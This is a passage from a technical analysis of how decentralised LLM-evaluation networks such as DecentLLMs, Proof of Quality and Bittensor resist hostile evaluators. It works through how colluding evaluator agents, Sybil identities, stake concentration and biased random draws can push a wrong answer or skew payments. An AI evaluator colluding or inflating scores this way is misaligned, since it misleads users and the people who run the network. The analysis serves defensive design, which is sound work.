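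Adding evaluators doesn't solve the problem if the hostile share stays the same. Acharya and colleagues wrote in their abstract for the ICML website that the error shrinks as the panel grows, at a rate that would halve it each time the panel quadruples. In the full paper, they call an earlier theorem with this rate incorrect. Their corrected limit on the error depends on the hostile share and on how far the honest scores spread, and it doesn't shrink to zero however many evaluators there are.

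### Can one evaluator move the mean without limit?

Acharya and colleagues' main argument against the mean is that a single corrupted evaluator can shift it by any amount, regardless of the size of the panel. In their proof, the corrupted score's distance from the truth grows in proportion to the number of evaluators. With 10 evaluators, a score that is 500 points off shifts the mean by 50 points, and with 100 evaluators, the same shift requires a score that is 5,000 points off.

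Neither score is possible on a scale from 0 to 100. If the network rejects scores outside the scale, *m* hostile evaluators out of *n* can shift the mean by at most 100*m*/*n* points. One hostile evaluator in nine can shift it by about 11 points, and one in 100 by one point, so a larger group does reduce each evaluator's influence. The paper says elsewhere that its software only produces scores within the scale.

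The most dramatic experimental result has the same weakness. With 40% of the scores replaced by values far outside the scale, the mean's error on HelpSteer 2 was about 4,951, about 540 times the geometric median's error of about 9.2. But HelpSteer 2's scale runs from 0 to 4, so any guess within the scale would have a smaller error than either rule. A range check would have removed nearly all of the replaced scores before they were combined.

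Such a check is still worth having, because some out-of-range scores occurred naturally. The lowest score recorded on HelpSteer 2 was −1. Unreadable output was more common, affecting on average 0.59% of a model's scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest model failed a third of the time. If the software records these failures as missing instead of as zeros, they can't lower an answer's score.

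When every score must fall on a fixed scale, hostile evaluators cannot move any rule's result without limit, so the breakdown point no longer shows which rule is safer. Safety then depends on whether those evaluators can move the combined scores far enough to change the winner.

### Recalculating the DecentLLMs example

The scores that Jo and Park published for one question let us check this. The figures below are recalculated from their published totals and do not appear in their paper. G7, the best honest answer, has 710 points from the eight honest evaluators, and G9, the hostile answer, has 181. Each colluding evaluator gives 100 points to G9 and 0 to every other answer.

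| Colluding evaluators | Mean, G7 | Mean, G9 | Median, G7 | Median, G9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 84 | 34 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 43.7 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 82 | 38 |
| 6 | 50.7 | **55.8** | 74 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 47.3 | **58.7** | 66 | 39 |
| 8 | 44.4 | **61.3** | 33 | **69.5** |

Bold figures show where G9 beats G7. The mean withstands five colluders, because each one closes the gap of 529 points by 100. The median of the totals withstands seven, which is every minority there can be with eight honest evaluators. (G6, which is also correct, ties with G7 on the median when there are one or seven colluders.)

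The plain mean withstands five colluders here and fails at six, which is far better than you would expect from its breakdown point. A trimmed mean that drops up to four scores at each end does no better. Dropping five scores at each end raises the number of colluders it withstands to six.

In Jo and Park's test, the geometric median of the full vectors withstood only six colluders out of 15 evaluators, although seven is also below its breakdown point. This is probably because the honest evaluators disagreed about individual criteria. If each evaluator had given the same mark on all five criteria, the geometric median would have matched the median of the totals and withstood seven.

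Colluders have an advantage under the geometric median because their vectors are identical. The geometric median equals their shared vector if the directions from that vector to the honest ones differ enough from one another. With eight honest evaluators and seven colluders, those directions must spread by roughly 29 degrees on average around a common centre. With six colluders, they must spread by about 41 degrees. Jo and Park published only the totals, so readers cannot check whether this happened in their test.

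### The gap between answers

Colluders could do better by promoting a more plausible wrong answer than G9. The next table shows how many colluders each rule would have withstood, using the same published totals:

| Answer that the colluders promote | Points from honest evaluators | Highest honest score | Mean withstands | Median of totals withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G9 | 181 | 39 | 5 | 7 |
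| G4 | 344 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| G0 | 384 | 75 | 3 | 6 |
| G5 | 412 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| G8 | 643 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from the mean to the median lets the network withstand up to four more colluders. The number it can withstand falls by five with the mean and seven with the median when G9 is replaced by G8. The quality of the wrong answer and the spread of the honest scores therefore matter at least as much as the choice of rule.

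Under the mean, whether colluders can lift an answer above G7 depends on the gap in points, since each colluder closes 100 points of that gap. Under the median, it depends on whether the honest scores for the two answers overlap. The lowest honest score for G7 is 66, and no honest evaluator gave G9 or G4 more than 50, so no minority of colluders can lift either of them above G7. But one honest evaluator gave G0 75, another gave G5 94, and two gave G8 full marks, so colluders need to supply fewer high scores for these answers.

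## How many evaluators an attacker needs

An attacker controls some share of the agents in the network, and the number of evaluators this gives them depends on how the network chooses which agents evaluate. An attacker with well under half of the agents can still end up with most of the votes.

### Choosing roles

Suppose an attacker runs five agents in a network of 18, with nine generators and nine evaluators. If agents choose their own roles, all five can become evaluators and outvote the other four. The 13 honest agents are a large majority of the network, but nine of them are generators and have no vote.

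Random assignment makes this much harder. There are 48,620 ways to pick nine evaluators from 18 agents. The attacker needs all five of its agents to be picked, which leaves four places for the 13 honest agents, and there are 715 ways to fill them. The probability is therefore 715/48,620, or about 1.5%.

| Agents the attacker runs, out of 18 | Chance of holding at least five of the nine evaluator places |
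|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6.6% |
| 7 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 31.9% |

In the last row, honest agents outnumber the attacker's agents ten to eight, yet the attacker controls the evaluators almost a third of the time. DecentLLMs requires an honest majority among the evaluators, which an honest majority in the network does not guarantee.

The risk also depends on how often the network repeats the draw. If it assigns roles once, an attacker with five agents has a 1.5% chance of controlling every result from then on. If it redraws for each request, the same attacker controls about 15 requests in every thousand and has a 77% chance of controlling at least one in 100. Redrawing is therefore worse if a single bad answer can do lasting damage.

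### Drawing a committee

In DecentLLMs every evaluator reads every answer, which becomes too expensive as the pool grows. A network can instead draw a small committee for each request. If a share *p* of a large pool is compromised, a random committee of *k* members has a compromised majority with probability

Σ C(*k*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*k*−*j*),

where the sum runs over every *j* greater than *k*/2 and C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *k*.

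| Compromised share of the pool | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

Enlarging the committee works well against a small attacker, but much less well against one that controls nearly half of the pool. Getting the risk below 1% takes 13 members if 20% of the pool is compromised, but more than a hundred if 40% is. Every member has to read the answers, so a committee of 15 does five times as much reading as a committee of three.

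Sampling can also create a risk that the full pool doesn't have. If all 15 evaluators vote, three hostile ones can't form a majority. If the network draws a committee of three from the 15, hostile evaluators hold at least two of the three seats, and so a majority, about 8% of the time.

Even-sized committees are a poor choice. In a committee of four, two colluders who both give a zero cut the median to half the lower honest score. If 20% of evaluators are compromised, a committee of four has an 18% chance of including at least two colluders, compared with 10% for a committee of three.

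All these figures understate the danger when a plausible wrong answer is available, because the attacker may then need less than a majority of the committee.

### Who runs the draw

The percentages assume that evaluators are drawn fairly, but in an open network no one can be trusted to run the draw. The usual solution is public randomness, a random number that anyone can check but no one can predict or influence. Each agent puts the number into the same formula and gets the same list of evaluators.

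If the attacker learns the number used to select the committee early, it can bribe the two members it needs or knock their machines offline. It could also generate new identities until the formula picks one of them. The network should therefore close registration and collect the generators' answers before it reveals the number.

A simple way to produce a shared random value is for each participant to publish a hash of a secret number, which fixes the number without revealing it. Everyone then reveals their numbers, and the network combines them. But whoever reveals last already knows everyone else's numbers, so they can work out the result with and without their own, and stay silent if they prefer the result without it. An attacker who controls the last *m* contributions can choose among up to 2^*m* results.

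Ethereum, a blockchain that combines contributions from its participants into a random value used to assign their duties, offers a practical example of this. *Byzantine takeover attack*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how attackers with about a third of the staked money could choose among 512 random values by withholding some of their contributions. If an attacker with 20% of an evaluator pool could choose among 512 randomly drawn committees of 15, its chance of controlling the committee would rise from 0.4% to 89%. With committees of three, even eight draws would raise its chance from 10% to 58%.

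A network can counter this by having participants split their secrets among the others in advance, so that a large enough group can reconstruct a missing one. But if half of the participants are enough, an attacker who controls half can reconstruct all the secrets early, so the draw also requires an honest majority among its participants.

### Proof of Quality

Proof of Quality schemes use committees of this kind. Proving cryptographically that a large model ran correctly is too slow for a chat service, so small, fast models score the answers instead. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which one generator answers a prompt and one to three randomly drawn evaluators score the answer from 0 to 10. The mean score helps set the payments. Each round has only one answer, so the scores affect what the generator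 earns but not which answer the user sees.

In January 2026 the same team, from the company DGrid AI, tested more resistant rules in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. Five small open models answered 400 prompts, half of them questions about a passage and half news articles to summarise. Five evaluators scored all 2,000 answers by comparing them with reference answers. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *PoQ-Judge* that a live network would not have reference answers.

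The simulation then replayed the recorded scores for 5,000 rounds per setting, usually with a random committee of three. Malicious evaluators started from the score they would honestly have given and changed it in one of four ways:

- adding random noise
- raising it by a fixed amount (boosting)
- lowering it by a fixed amount (sabotage)
- making a larger change in a random direction, but only some of the time (the "strategic" attack)

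The table gives the change in generators' average reward when 80% of the evaluators were malicious. The last column uses a mean weighted by each evaluator's record, which a later section explains.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Strategic | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
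| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median and trimmed mean columns are identical because the trimmed mean always drops at least one score from each end, which leaves only the middle score when there are three.

Under sabotage and boosting, the robust rules did worse than the mean. When four of the five evaluators are malicious, they hold a majority on every committee of three. Suppose honest evaluators would all give the same score, and each malicious one lowers it by *b*. Six of the ten possible committees have two malicious members, which lowers the mean by 2*b*/3, and the other four have three, which lowers it by *b*. The average drop is 0.8*b*. The median drops by *b* on every committee, because it ignores a lone honest score just as it would a lone malicious one. The measured gap was smaller, presumably because scores stop at 0 and 10 and real evaluators disagree.

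The mild results for the two random attacks also call for caution, because overpayments and underpayments largely cancel out over 5,000 rounds. The average can be stable even when individual rounds have large errors.

An attacker with 80% of the evaluators is also an extreme case. The paper tabulates results only for this share and plots the lower ones. In a pool of five, one malicious evaluator can never control a committee of three. Two control 30% of the committees and three control 70%, so the robust rules' advantage should shrink well before the attacker reaches 80%.

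### Rewards are not answers

Rewards measure quality only indirectly. The answers were the same with and without the attack, so a 57% cut in rewards means that honest generators were underpaid. The paper likewise treats the gain from boosting as inflated payouts.

The attackers also treated every generator alike. Lowering all scores by the same amount generally leaves the best answer on top, so a network that picks answers by score might return the same one it would have without the attack. An attacker who wanted to change the choice would raise an ally's scores and lower its rivals' scores. The simulation doesn't include this attack, so it can't be used to estimate how often a user of a network like DecentLLMs would get a worse answer.

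### What a larger committee costs

The same simulation varied the committee size from one to five evaluators. The average reward per evaluator fell from 0.935 to 0.808, while the generator's stayed at about 0.54. Evaluators earn more when they agree with the combined score, and the paper attributes the fall to the greater chance of disagreement in larger groups. About three-quarters of the fall came from adding the second evaluator, partly because the formula compares a lone evaluator with itself, so it always agrees.

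As evaluators are added, the total paid to them rises much faster than the reward for each one falls. If the network paid these amounts in the same currency, three evaluators would together earn about 4.6 times as much as the generator whose answer they judged, and five would earn 7.5 times as much.

The paper suggests saving money by enlarging the committee only when the network detects manipulation. This is risky if detection relies on finding outliers, because two colluders on a committee of three can submit the same false score and make the honest member the outlier.

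### One owner, many identities

Drawing evaluators fairly helps little if one person can register most of them. The simulation doesn't model this because it fixes the malicious share in advance. With 80 honest evaluators in the pool, an attacker with one identity holds about 1% of the places. With 20 identities it holds 20%, and with 81 it has a majority.

Douceur named this the Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that a large network cannot realistically prevent it without a central authority to certify identities. Agents know each other only through messages, and they cannot tell from those messages whether two identities share an owner.

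Without an authority, the obvious defence is an entry test meant to stop one machine from joining twice. Douceur considers three: replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data, and solving a computational puzzle. These tests measure resources, so someone with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as 50 members. The network must also test every identity at the same time, or one machine can pass, free its resources and pass again under another name, any number of times.

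Accepted members could vouch for new ones, but this fails once the attacker has enough accepted identities to supply the required number of vouches. Those identities can then vouch for as many others as the attacker likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get extra identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. If a newcomer needs ten vouches and there are 100 honest members, the attacker can divide the members into ten groups of ten and present a different identity to each group.

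The expensive hardware needed to run a capable language model doesn't reliably limit how many evaluator identities an attacker can have. With small committees, most identities are idle at any moment, so one machine can do the judging for whichever of them the network draws. A hostile evaluator that always scores its ally 100 and everyone else zero can skip reading the answers, so it doesn't need to run a model at all.

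Multiple identities reduce the share of dishonest *owners* that a network can withstand. By Douceur's rule, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/*g* of faulty owners if each can present *g* identities. If φ is one half and *g* is five, the limit is a tenth of owners. If the fake identities add to the total, the limit rises to a sixth, because ten dishonest owners out of 60 would have 50 identities, as many as the 50 honest owners.

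Official identity checks would limit each person to one agent, but someone would have to run them, and owners could no longer join anonymously. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) instead uses social networks. It assumes that an attacker can invent many people but cannot form many real friendships with honest ones. Companies and strangers that rent out computing power may have no such friendships to check.

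### Staked money

Many open networks instead require a deposit, known as a stake. If each of the 80 honest evaluators has staked 1,000 tokens, an attacker needs more than 80,000 tokens to outnumber them. But the attacker needs only 20,000 tokens to get 20 identities out of 100, which is enough to control about one in ten committees of three.

The attacker gets the deposit back unless the network confiscates it. Confiscation works well for provable offences, such as signing two conflicting messages. A dishonest quality score is much harder to prove, because honest evaluators can also disagree widely.

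A network can also weight each evaluator's score by its stake. This removes the incentive for Sybil attacks, in which one owner poses as several evaluators, because 1,000 tokens carry the same weight in one account as they do split across ten. But the network then relies on honest evaluators holding most of the stake, rather than on most evaluators being honest.

### Bittensor's consensus rule

Bittensor, a large working example, is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for running AI services. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one kind of task and holding up to 256 participants. Generators (called miners) do the work, and evaluators (called validators) score them. Each group receives 41% of the subnet's newly created currency, and the subnet's owner gets the remaining 18%. As in Proof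 of Quality, the scores determine payments.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a page of its technical documentation, sets out how the network combines the scores:

1. Each evaluator gives every generator a weight, which is its view of that generator's share of the useful work.
2. For each generator, the network finds the highest weight that evaluators with at least half of the stake support. This is a median that counts tokens instead of evaluators.
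3. It cuts any higher weight down to that level.
4. It averages the resulting weights in proportion to stake, and pays each generator according to its share of the total.

Suppose evaluators with 60% of the stake give a generator a weight of 0.10, and a colluder with the other 40% gives it 0.90. An ordinary stake-weighted average would be 0.42. Bittensor's rule cuts the 0.90 to 0.10, so the average is 0.10, the same as it would be without the colluder.

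However, the rule only protects against inflated scores. If the colluder gives the generator zero, the median stays at 0.10, but the rule doesn't raise the zero to match, so the average falls to 0.06, a loss of 40%. If the colluder marks down all honest generators equally, most of the loss cancels out when the network converts the averages into shares, but a rival marked down alone loses income. Marking down a rival also reduces the colluder's own payment, because evaluators earn by backing generators that others also rate highly.

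The one-half threshold is a setting called kappa. Bittensor's documentation page *kappa* explains that only the network's central governance can change it, and that lowering it would let smaller coalitions set the consensus. Raising it also has a drawback, because in Bittensor's simulations a threshold of 60% gave no protection when honest evaluators held less than 60% of the stake.

### How a minority of stake can grow

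Participants can add the payments they receive to their stake. When votes are weighted by stake, an attacker whose share of the payments exceeds its share of the stake therefore gains voting power over time. A simple count of agents does not have this problem.

Bittensor simulated this in networks of 512 participants, 64 of them evaluators, with a single attacker whose evaluators favoured its own generators. Honest evaluators started with 60% of the stake. How much of the useful work the honest generators had to do for them to keep that share depended on how much individual scores varied:

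| Variation in scores, relative to their average | Useful work needed from honest generators |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 73% |

The more evaluators normally disagree, the easier it is to hide a biased score. Bittensor reports that scores typically vary by 20% to 40% in practice. It compares the resulting weakness to Bitcoin's 51% attack and calls it a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which an attacker with 40% of the stake who does at least 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority. This attack is expensive because the attacker has to run good generators for a long time, but it starts from a minority stake that the median is supposed to guard against.

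### Who holds the stake

How hard it is to assemble 40% or 51% of the stake depends on how widely the stake is spread. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed records from all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets held a majority. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, but the blockchain data behind their figures are public.

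The 90% figure includes generators' wallets, whose stake doesn't affect the scoring. Among evaluators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%, still a majority. These percentages are hard to interpret because some subnets in the study had over 10,000 wallets, far more than can take part at once, so the totals must include many that had left. The daily snapshots are a better guide, and they show that 1–2% of wallets were typically enough for a majority, or about three to five in a full subnet of 256.

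One owner can have several wallets, and an evaluator's stake can include tokens that many other people have assigned to it. Those people could move their tokens if they noticed the evaluator cheating, but until they moved them, the few evaluators they had backed would decide the scores.

The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor made a major change to its staking system. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration, so their figures may not describe the network today.

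They propose capping each wallet's voting stake at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. When they applied this cap to the historical data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that holders would not move their tokens in response. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, a holder of 10,000 could regain full voting power by splitting them evenly across ten wallets. The limited number of places in a subnet would make this harder, though a large holder can afford more places than a small one. Any rule that gives large stakes less weight per token gives their owners a reason to split them, which brings back the Sybil problem that stake weighting had removed.

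## When honest evaluators are wrong, alone or together

A rule that resists extreme scores preserves the judgment of most honest evaluators, even when that judgment is wrong. In the question that Jo and Park published in full, the wrong answer G8 scored 83.0 and beat two correct ones, G2 with 80.4 and G3 with 55.6. The hostile evaluator is very unlikely to have caused this, because it gave all three answers zero.

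Five of the eight honest evaluators gave G8 a higher total than G2, one gave them the same total, and only GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B preferred G2. None preferred G3 to G8, so no reasonable way of combining their scores could have put G3 ahead of G8.

For G2, the ordinary average does better than the median of the totals. The average puts G2 ahead of G8, by 72.3 points to 71.4, while the median puts it behind, by 79 to 82. Qwen3-235B gave G8 only 49 points, which counts in full towards the average but hardly affects the median. A robust rule discounts an unusually low score whether it comes from a hostile evaluator or from an honest one that has spotted a mistake.

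The scoring criteria may be part of the problem. Jo and Park ask evaluators to look for contradictions of known facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context of the question, and faulty logic. None of the five criteria measures whether the final answer is correct. An answer that follows the instructions and argues well from a false fact can get full marks on three of them, or 60 points out of 100.

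### An evaluator that scores backwards

The January 2026 Proof of Quality study, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, measured how accurate single evaluators are. It compared their scores for 2,000 answers with a separate measure of quality, the overlap in words between each answer and a reference answer. If *p* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *r* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, the overlap is

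F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

The table shows how closely each evaluator's scores followed this measure. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means the evaluator tends to give better answers lower scores.

| Evaluator or rule | All answers | Questions about a passage | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity model 1 (paraphrase) | 0.754 | 0.872 | 0.519 |
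| Similarity model 2 (MiniLM) | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.576 |
| Similarity model 3 (STSb) | 0.733 | 0.863 | 0.433 |
| Cross-encoder (MiniLM) | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.425 |
| Cross-encoder (DeBERTa) | −0.487 | −0.635 | 0.071 |
| Mean of all five | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Median of all five | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Trimmed mean of all five | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |

The similarity models turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, while the cross-encoders read both texts together. The DeBERTa cross-encoder was an honest evaluator, but it scored answers to questions backwards. Its developers had trained it to decide whether one statement follows from another, rather than to score answers.

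That one evaluator made the mean less accurate than any of the three similarity models alone. The median did much better because the similarity models are a majority of the five, so the middle score always lies within the range of their scores. If three of the five evaluators had worked like the DeBERTa model, the median would have fallen within the range of those three instead. Even in this pool, a random committee of three includes both cross-encoders three times in ten.

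The paraphrase model, the best single evaluator overall, narrowly beat the median across all answers and on questions about a passage, but not on summaries. This is a weak argument for relying on one evaluator, because the network would need reference answers to identify the best one. Picking one of the five at random would give an average correlation of only 0.43.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality. Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie". The wrong answer "Pierre Curie" gets an F1 of 0.5. The correct answer "It was Marie Curie who won the prize in 1911" gets only 0.36, because most of its words are not in the reference. (The calculation leaves out "the".)

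The more serious limitation is that all five evaluators saw the reference answer, which a live network lacks. They only had to judge whether two texts were similar, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is right.

### Scoring more aspects of an answer

A network could try to make up for weak evaluators by scoring several aspects of each answer. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, tested this on 2,000 answers to the same kinds of task. Their combined score was a weighted sum of six parts:

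- the standing of the model that wrote the answer
- that model's quality relative to its cost
- checks on length, format and repetition
- similarity to the reference answer
- how well the answer fits the question
- how closely the evaluators agree

The combined score had a correlation of 0.513 with the quality measure, compared with 0.754 for the best single evaluator. Two of its parts correlated negatively with the quality measure: fit with the question (−0.437) and agreement between evaluators (−0.384). Dropping both raised the combined score's correlation to 0.760. But Tian and colleagues appear to have chosen which parts to drop using the same 2,000 answers they tested the result on, so the 0.006 lead over the best evaluator may not hold for new answers.

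On questions about a passage, the correlation between evaluator agreement and answer quality was −0.553, so answers on which the evaluators agreed tended to be worse. This is a problem for any network that treats consensus as a sign of quality. An evaluator that scores backwards would produce the negative correlation, because it gives a good answer a low score while the others give it a high one, and the scores move closer together as the answer gets worse. On summaries, where the DeBERTa model's scores had almost no relation to quality, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.188.

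Some of the combined score's accuracy also came from knowing which model had written the answer. Without the two parts that use that information, the score's correlation fell from 0.513 to 0.341. In an open network, owners could raise their score by claiming to run a better model.

### Evaluators that need no reference answer

In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian and colleagues trained three small models to score an answer using only the question and the answer itself. They trained the models first on 45,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated, then on 1,400 question-answering and summarisation responses that GPT-4o mini had scored.

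The largest of the three, a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, reached a correlation of 0.747 on 300 answers it had not seen in training. The backwards evaluator is also a DeBERTa model of that size, but its correlation on the same answers was −0.363, so the difference came from training.

The best evaluator that saw the reference answers reached 0.647 on the same test. The two confidence intervals, 0.663 to 0.816 and 0.578 to 0.711, overlap, although the paper says they do not. Still, the result is decent evidence that a small evaluator can do without a reference answer on tasks like those it was trained on.

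The overall figure combines very different correlations for the tasks, 0.830 for questions about a passage and 0.199 for summaries. Tian and colleagues mainly blame the word-overlap measure, which is plausible because a good summary can use different words from the reference. Four of the five evaluators in the January study reached correlations between 0.43 and 0.58 on summaries against the same measure, but they could see the reference the measure depends on. Neither result establishes how well the trained evaluator judges summaries.

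Each question came with a passage that contained the answer, so the good result on questions does not show that the evaluator could judge answers that require outside knowledge.

All three trained evaluators learned from GPT-4o mini's scores, and the paper acknowledges that they may have inherited its blind spots. If every evaluator in a network ran one of these models, they could all make the same mistake on the same answer.

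### The effective number of evaluators

Averaging removes errors only if they differ between evaluators. Suppose *N* evaluators score an answer, each with a random error of variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of γ. The variance of their average contains *N* terms for single errors and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for pairs:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)γσ²] / *N*² = σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)γ] / *N*.

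For *M* independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)γ).

Nine evaluators with γ = 0.6 therefore count as 9/5.8, or about 1.6. Adding evaluators cannot raise this number above 1/γ, which is about 1.7 here.

Even this is optimistic if the evaluators share a constant bias, because the formula covers only random errors that average out to zero. If every evaluator overrates long answers by five points, the average score for those answers is also five points too high, however many evaluators there are.

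The formula applies to the mean and can be badly wrong for the median. Suppose five of nine evaluators run copies of one model and always give the same score, while the other four make independent errors. The average correlation between pairs is 0.28, so the formula gives an effective number of 2.8 evaluators. But the five copies are a majority, so the median always equals their score and is only as accurate as a single copy.

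### How much errors overlap in practice

*RoPoLL*, the Amazon study that tested robust rules on the scores of 13 open models, reports high correlations between the models, with a pairwise average of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. For nine evaluators, the formula gives an effective number of 1.8 at a correlation of 0.49 and 1.3 at 0.71.

However, these are correlations between scores, and the formula requires correlations between *errors*. Two good evaluators will agree because some answers are better than others. If true quality varies as much as each evaluator's error, their scores have a correlation of 0.5 even when their errors are independent.

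The same study also measured how often two models' scores were both close to the reference rating. This gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which make a panel of three worth about 1.5 independent evaluators. This is a better measure of shared error, but the correlations may still be too high because an odd reference rating makes every model look wrong at once.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a much lower correlation between errors, averaging 0.21 in their main group of ten evaluators. At that level, the ten are worth about 3.5 independent evaluators. Even so, in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better until they accounted for shared errors.

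Studies of models answering questions support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, two models that guessed at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so between models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. These results suggest that models are converging on the same mistakes as they improve.

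Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The study acknowledges this limitation and discusses a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

### Honest mistakes help attackers

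An attacker benefits whenever an honest evaluator happens to prefer the answer that the attacker is promoting. Suppose nine evaluators choose between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. Hostile evaluators always vote for the wrong one, and each honest evaluator does so by mistake on 20% of questions. The table shows how often the wrong answer wins:

| Hostile evaluators out of nine | Honest errors independent | Honest errors partly shared |
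|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 34% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, all honest evaluators get the same 10% of questions wrong. Each also gets one in nine of the remaining questions wrong, independently of the others, so each is still wrong 20% of the time.

With no attackers, the network fails five times as often when honest evaluators share errors than when they err independently. Adding evaluators would not bring the failure rate below 10%, because all the honest evaluators are wrong on the same 10% of questions.

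With three or four attackers, shared errors among honest evaluators do less harm than independent ones. Four attackers, for example, need only one of the five honest evaluators to err, and when honest evaluators err on the same questions, fewer questions have any honest error at all.

In both columns, an honest majority guarantees little when its members are often wrong. Reducing the rate of independent errors among honest evaluators from 20% to 10% would cut three attackers' chance of winning from 34% to 11%. Replacing one attacker with an honest evaluator, with the error rate still at 20%, would cut it only to 15%.

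### Accuracy levels off, but resistance keeps growing

A network might add evaluators to improve accuracy or to survive more compromised ones, and these aims call for different numbers. The table takes γ = 0.5 for the honest evaluators' errors:

| Evaluators | Effective number | Largest hostile minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 7 |
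| 101 | 2.0 | 50 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few evaluators. In *RoPoLL*'s tests, the error fell sharply between one evaluator and three, and a fourth made no clear difference. This is a good reason to stop at three when every evaluator is honest, but in an open network two colluders could then outvote the only honest evaluator.

The last column also assumes that evaluators become compromised independently. If five of nine run the same model and its developer releases a faulty update, a majority fails at once. The network's reliability therefore depends on how many different models its evaluators run, as well as how many machines there are.

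A candidate answer can mislead many evaluators at once, and a limit on the number of hostile evaluators does not protect against this. Tian and colleagues identify answers designed to inflate scores as a risk they did not study.

### Using different models

Using evaluators from different developers should reduce shared errors, since models from the same developer have been found to share more of them. If this cut γ from 0.6 to 0.3, nine evaluators would count as 2.6 independent ones instead of 1.6.

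Sharing a developer is an imperfect guide to how closely models' scores agree, though. On HelpSteer 2, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of each of two Qwen3 models, slightly higher than the 0.67 between the two Qwen3 models. The scores of three Nemotron models, which share a developer, correlated at only 0.26 to 0.39 with one another. These are again correlations between scores rather than errors, so the strong models may agree because they are right, and the Nemotron models may disagree because their scores are noisier.

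Choosing evaluators for being different can also backfire, because variety helps only among evaluators that are reasonably accurate. In the January Proof of Quality study, the evaluator that differed most from the others on average was the DeBERTa model that scored backwards.

Larger evaluators are not necessarily more accurate either. On UltraFeedback, Qwen3-32B had the smallest average error across the four criteria, ahead of models with more than 600 billion parameters. The reference ratings came from GPT-4, so this error partly measures how closely each model agrees with GPT-4. The three Claude models in the same comparison scored answers too low on every criterion. This bias matters less when a network only has to rank answers, because it lowers all their scores.

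*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether LLMs make different mistakes from decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading against a set of criteria. The two kinds of evaluator made correlated errors, even with each vendor's higher-tier models. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different base, had correlated errors in six of seven tests with graded scales.

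The vendor of Jev, the first decision model, warns that the model may take the wording of a criterion too literally. The researchers told the LLMs to watch for this problem, but the LLMs still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

The study could not determine why the evaluators' errors overlap. The possible explanations it suggests are literal reading by every model, unwritten conventions among the human graders, similar training, a reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement between the graders. Such disagreement would make the overlap look larger than it is, because if some human grades are wrong, two accurate evaluators will agree with each other more often than with the grades, even if they share no errors.

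### Tasks with known answers

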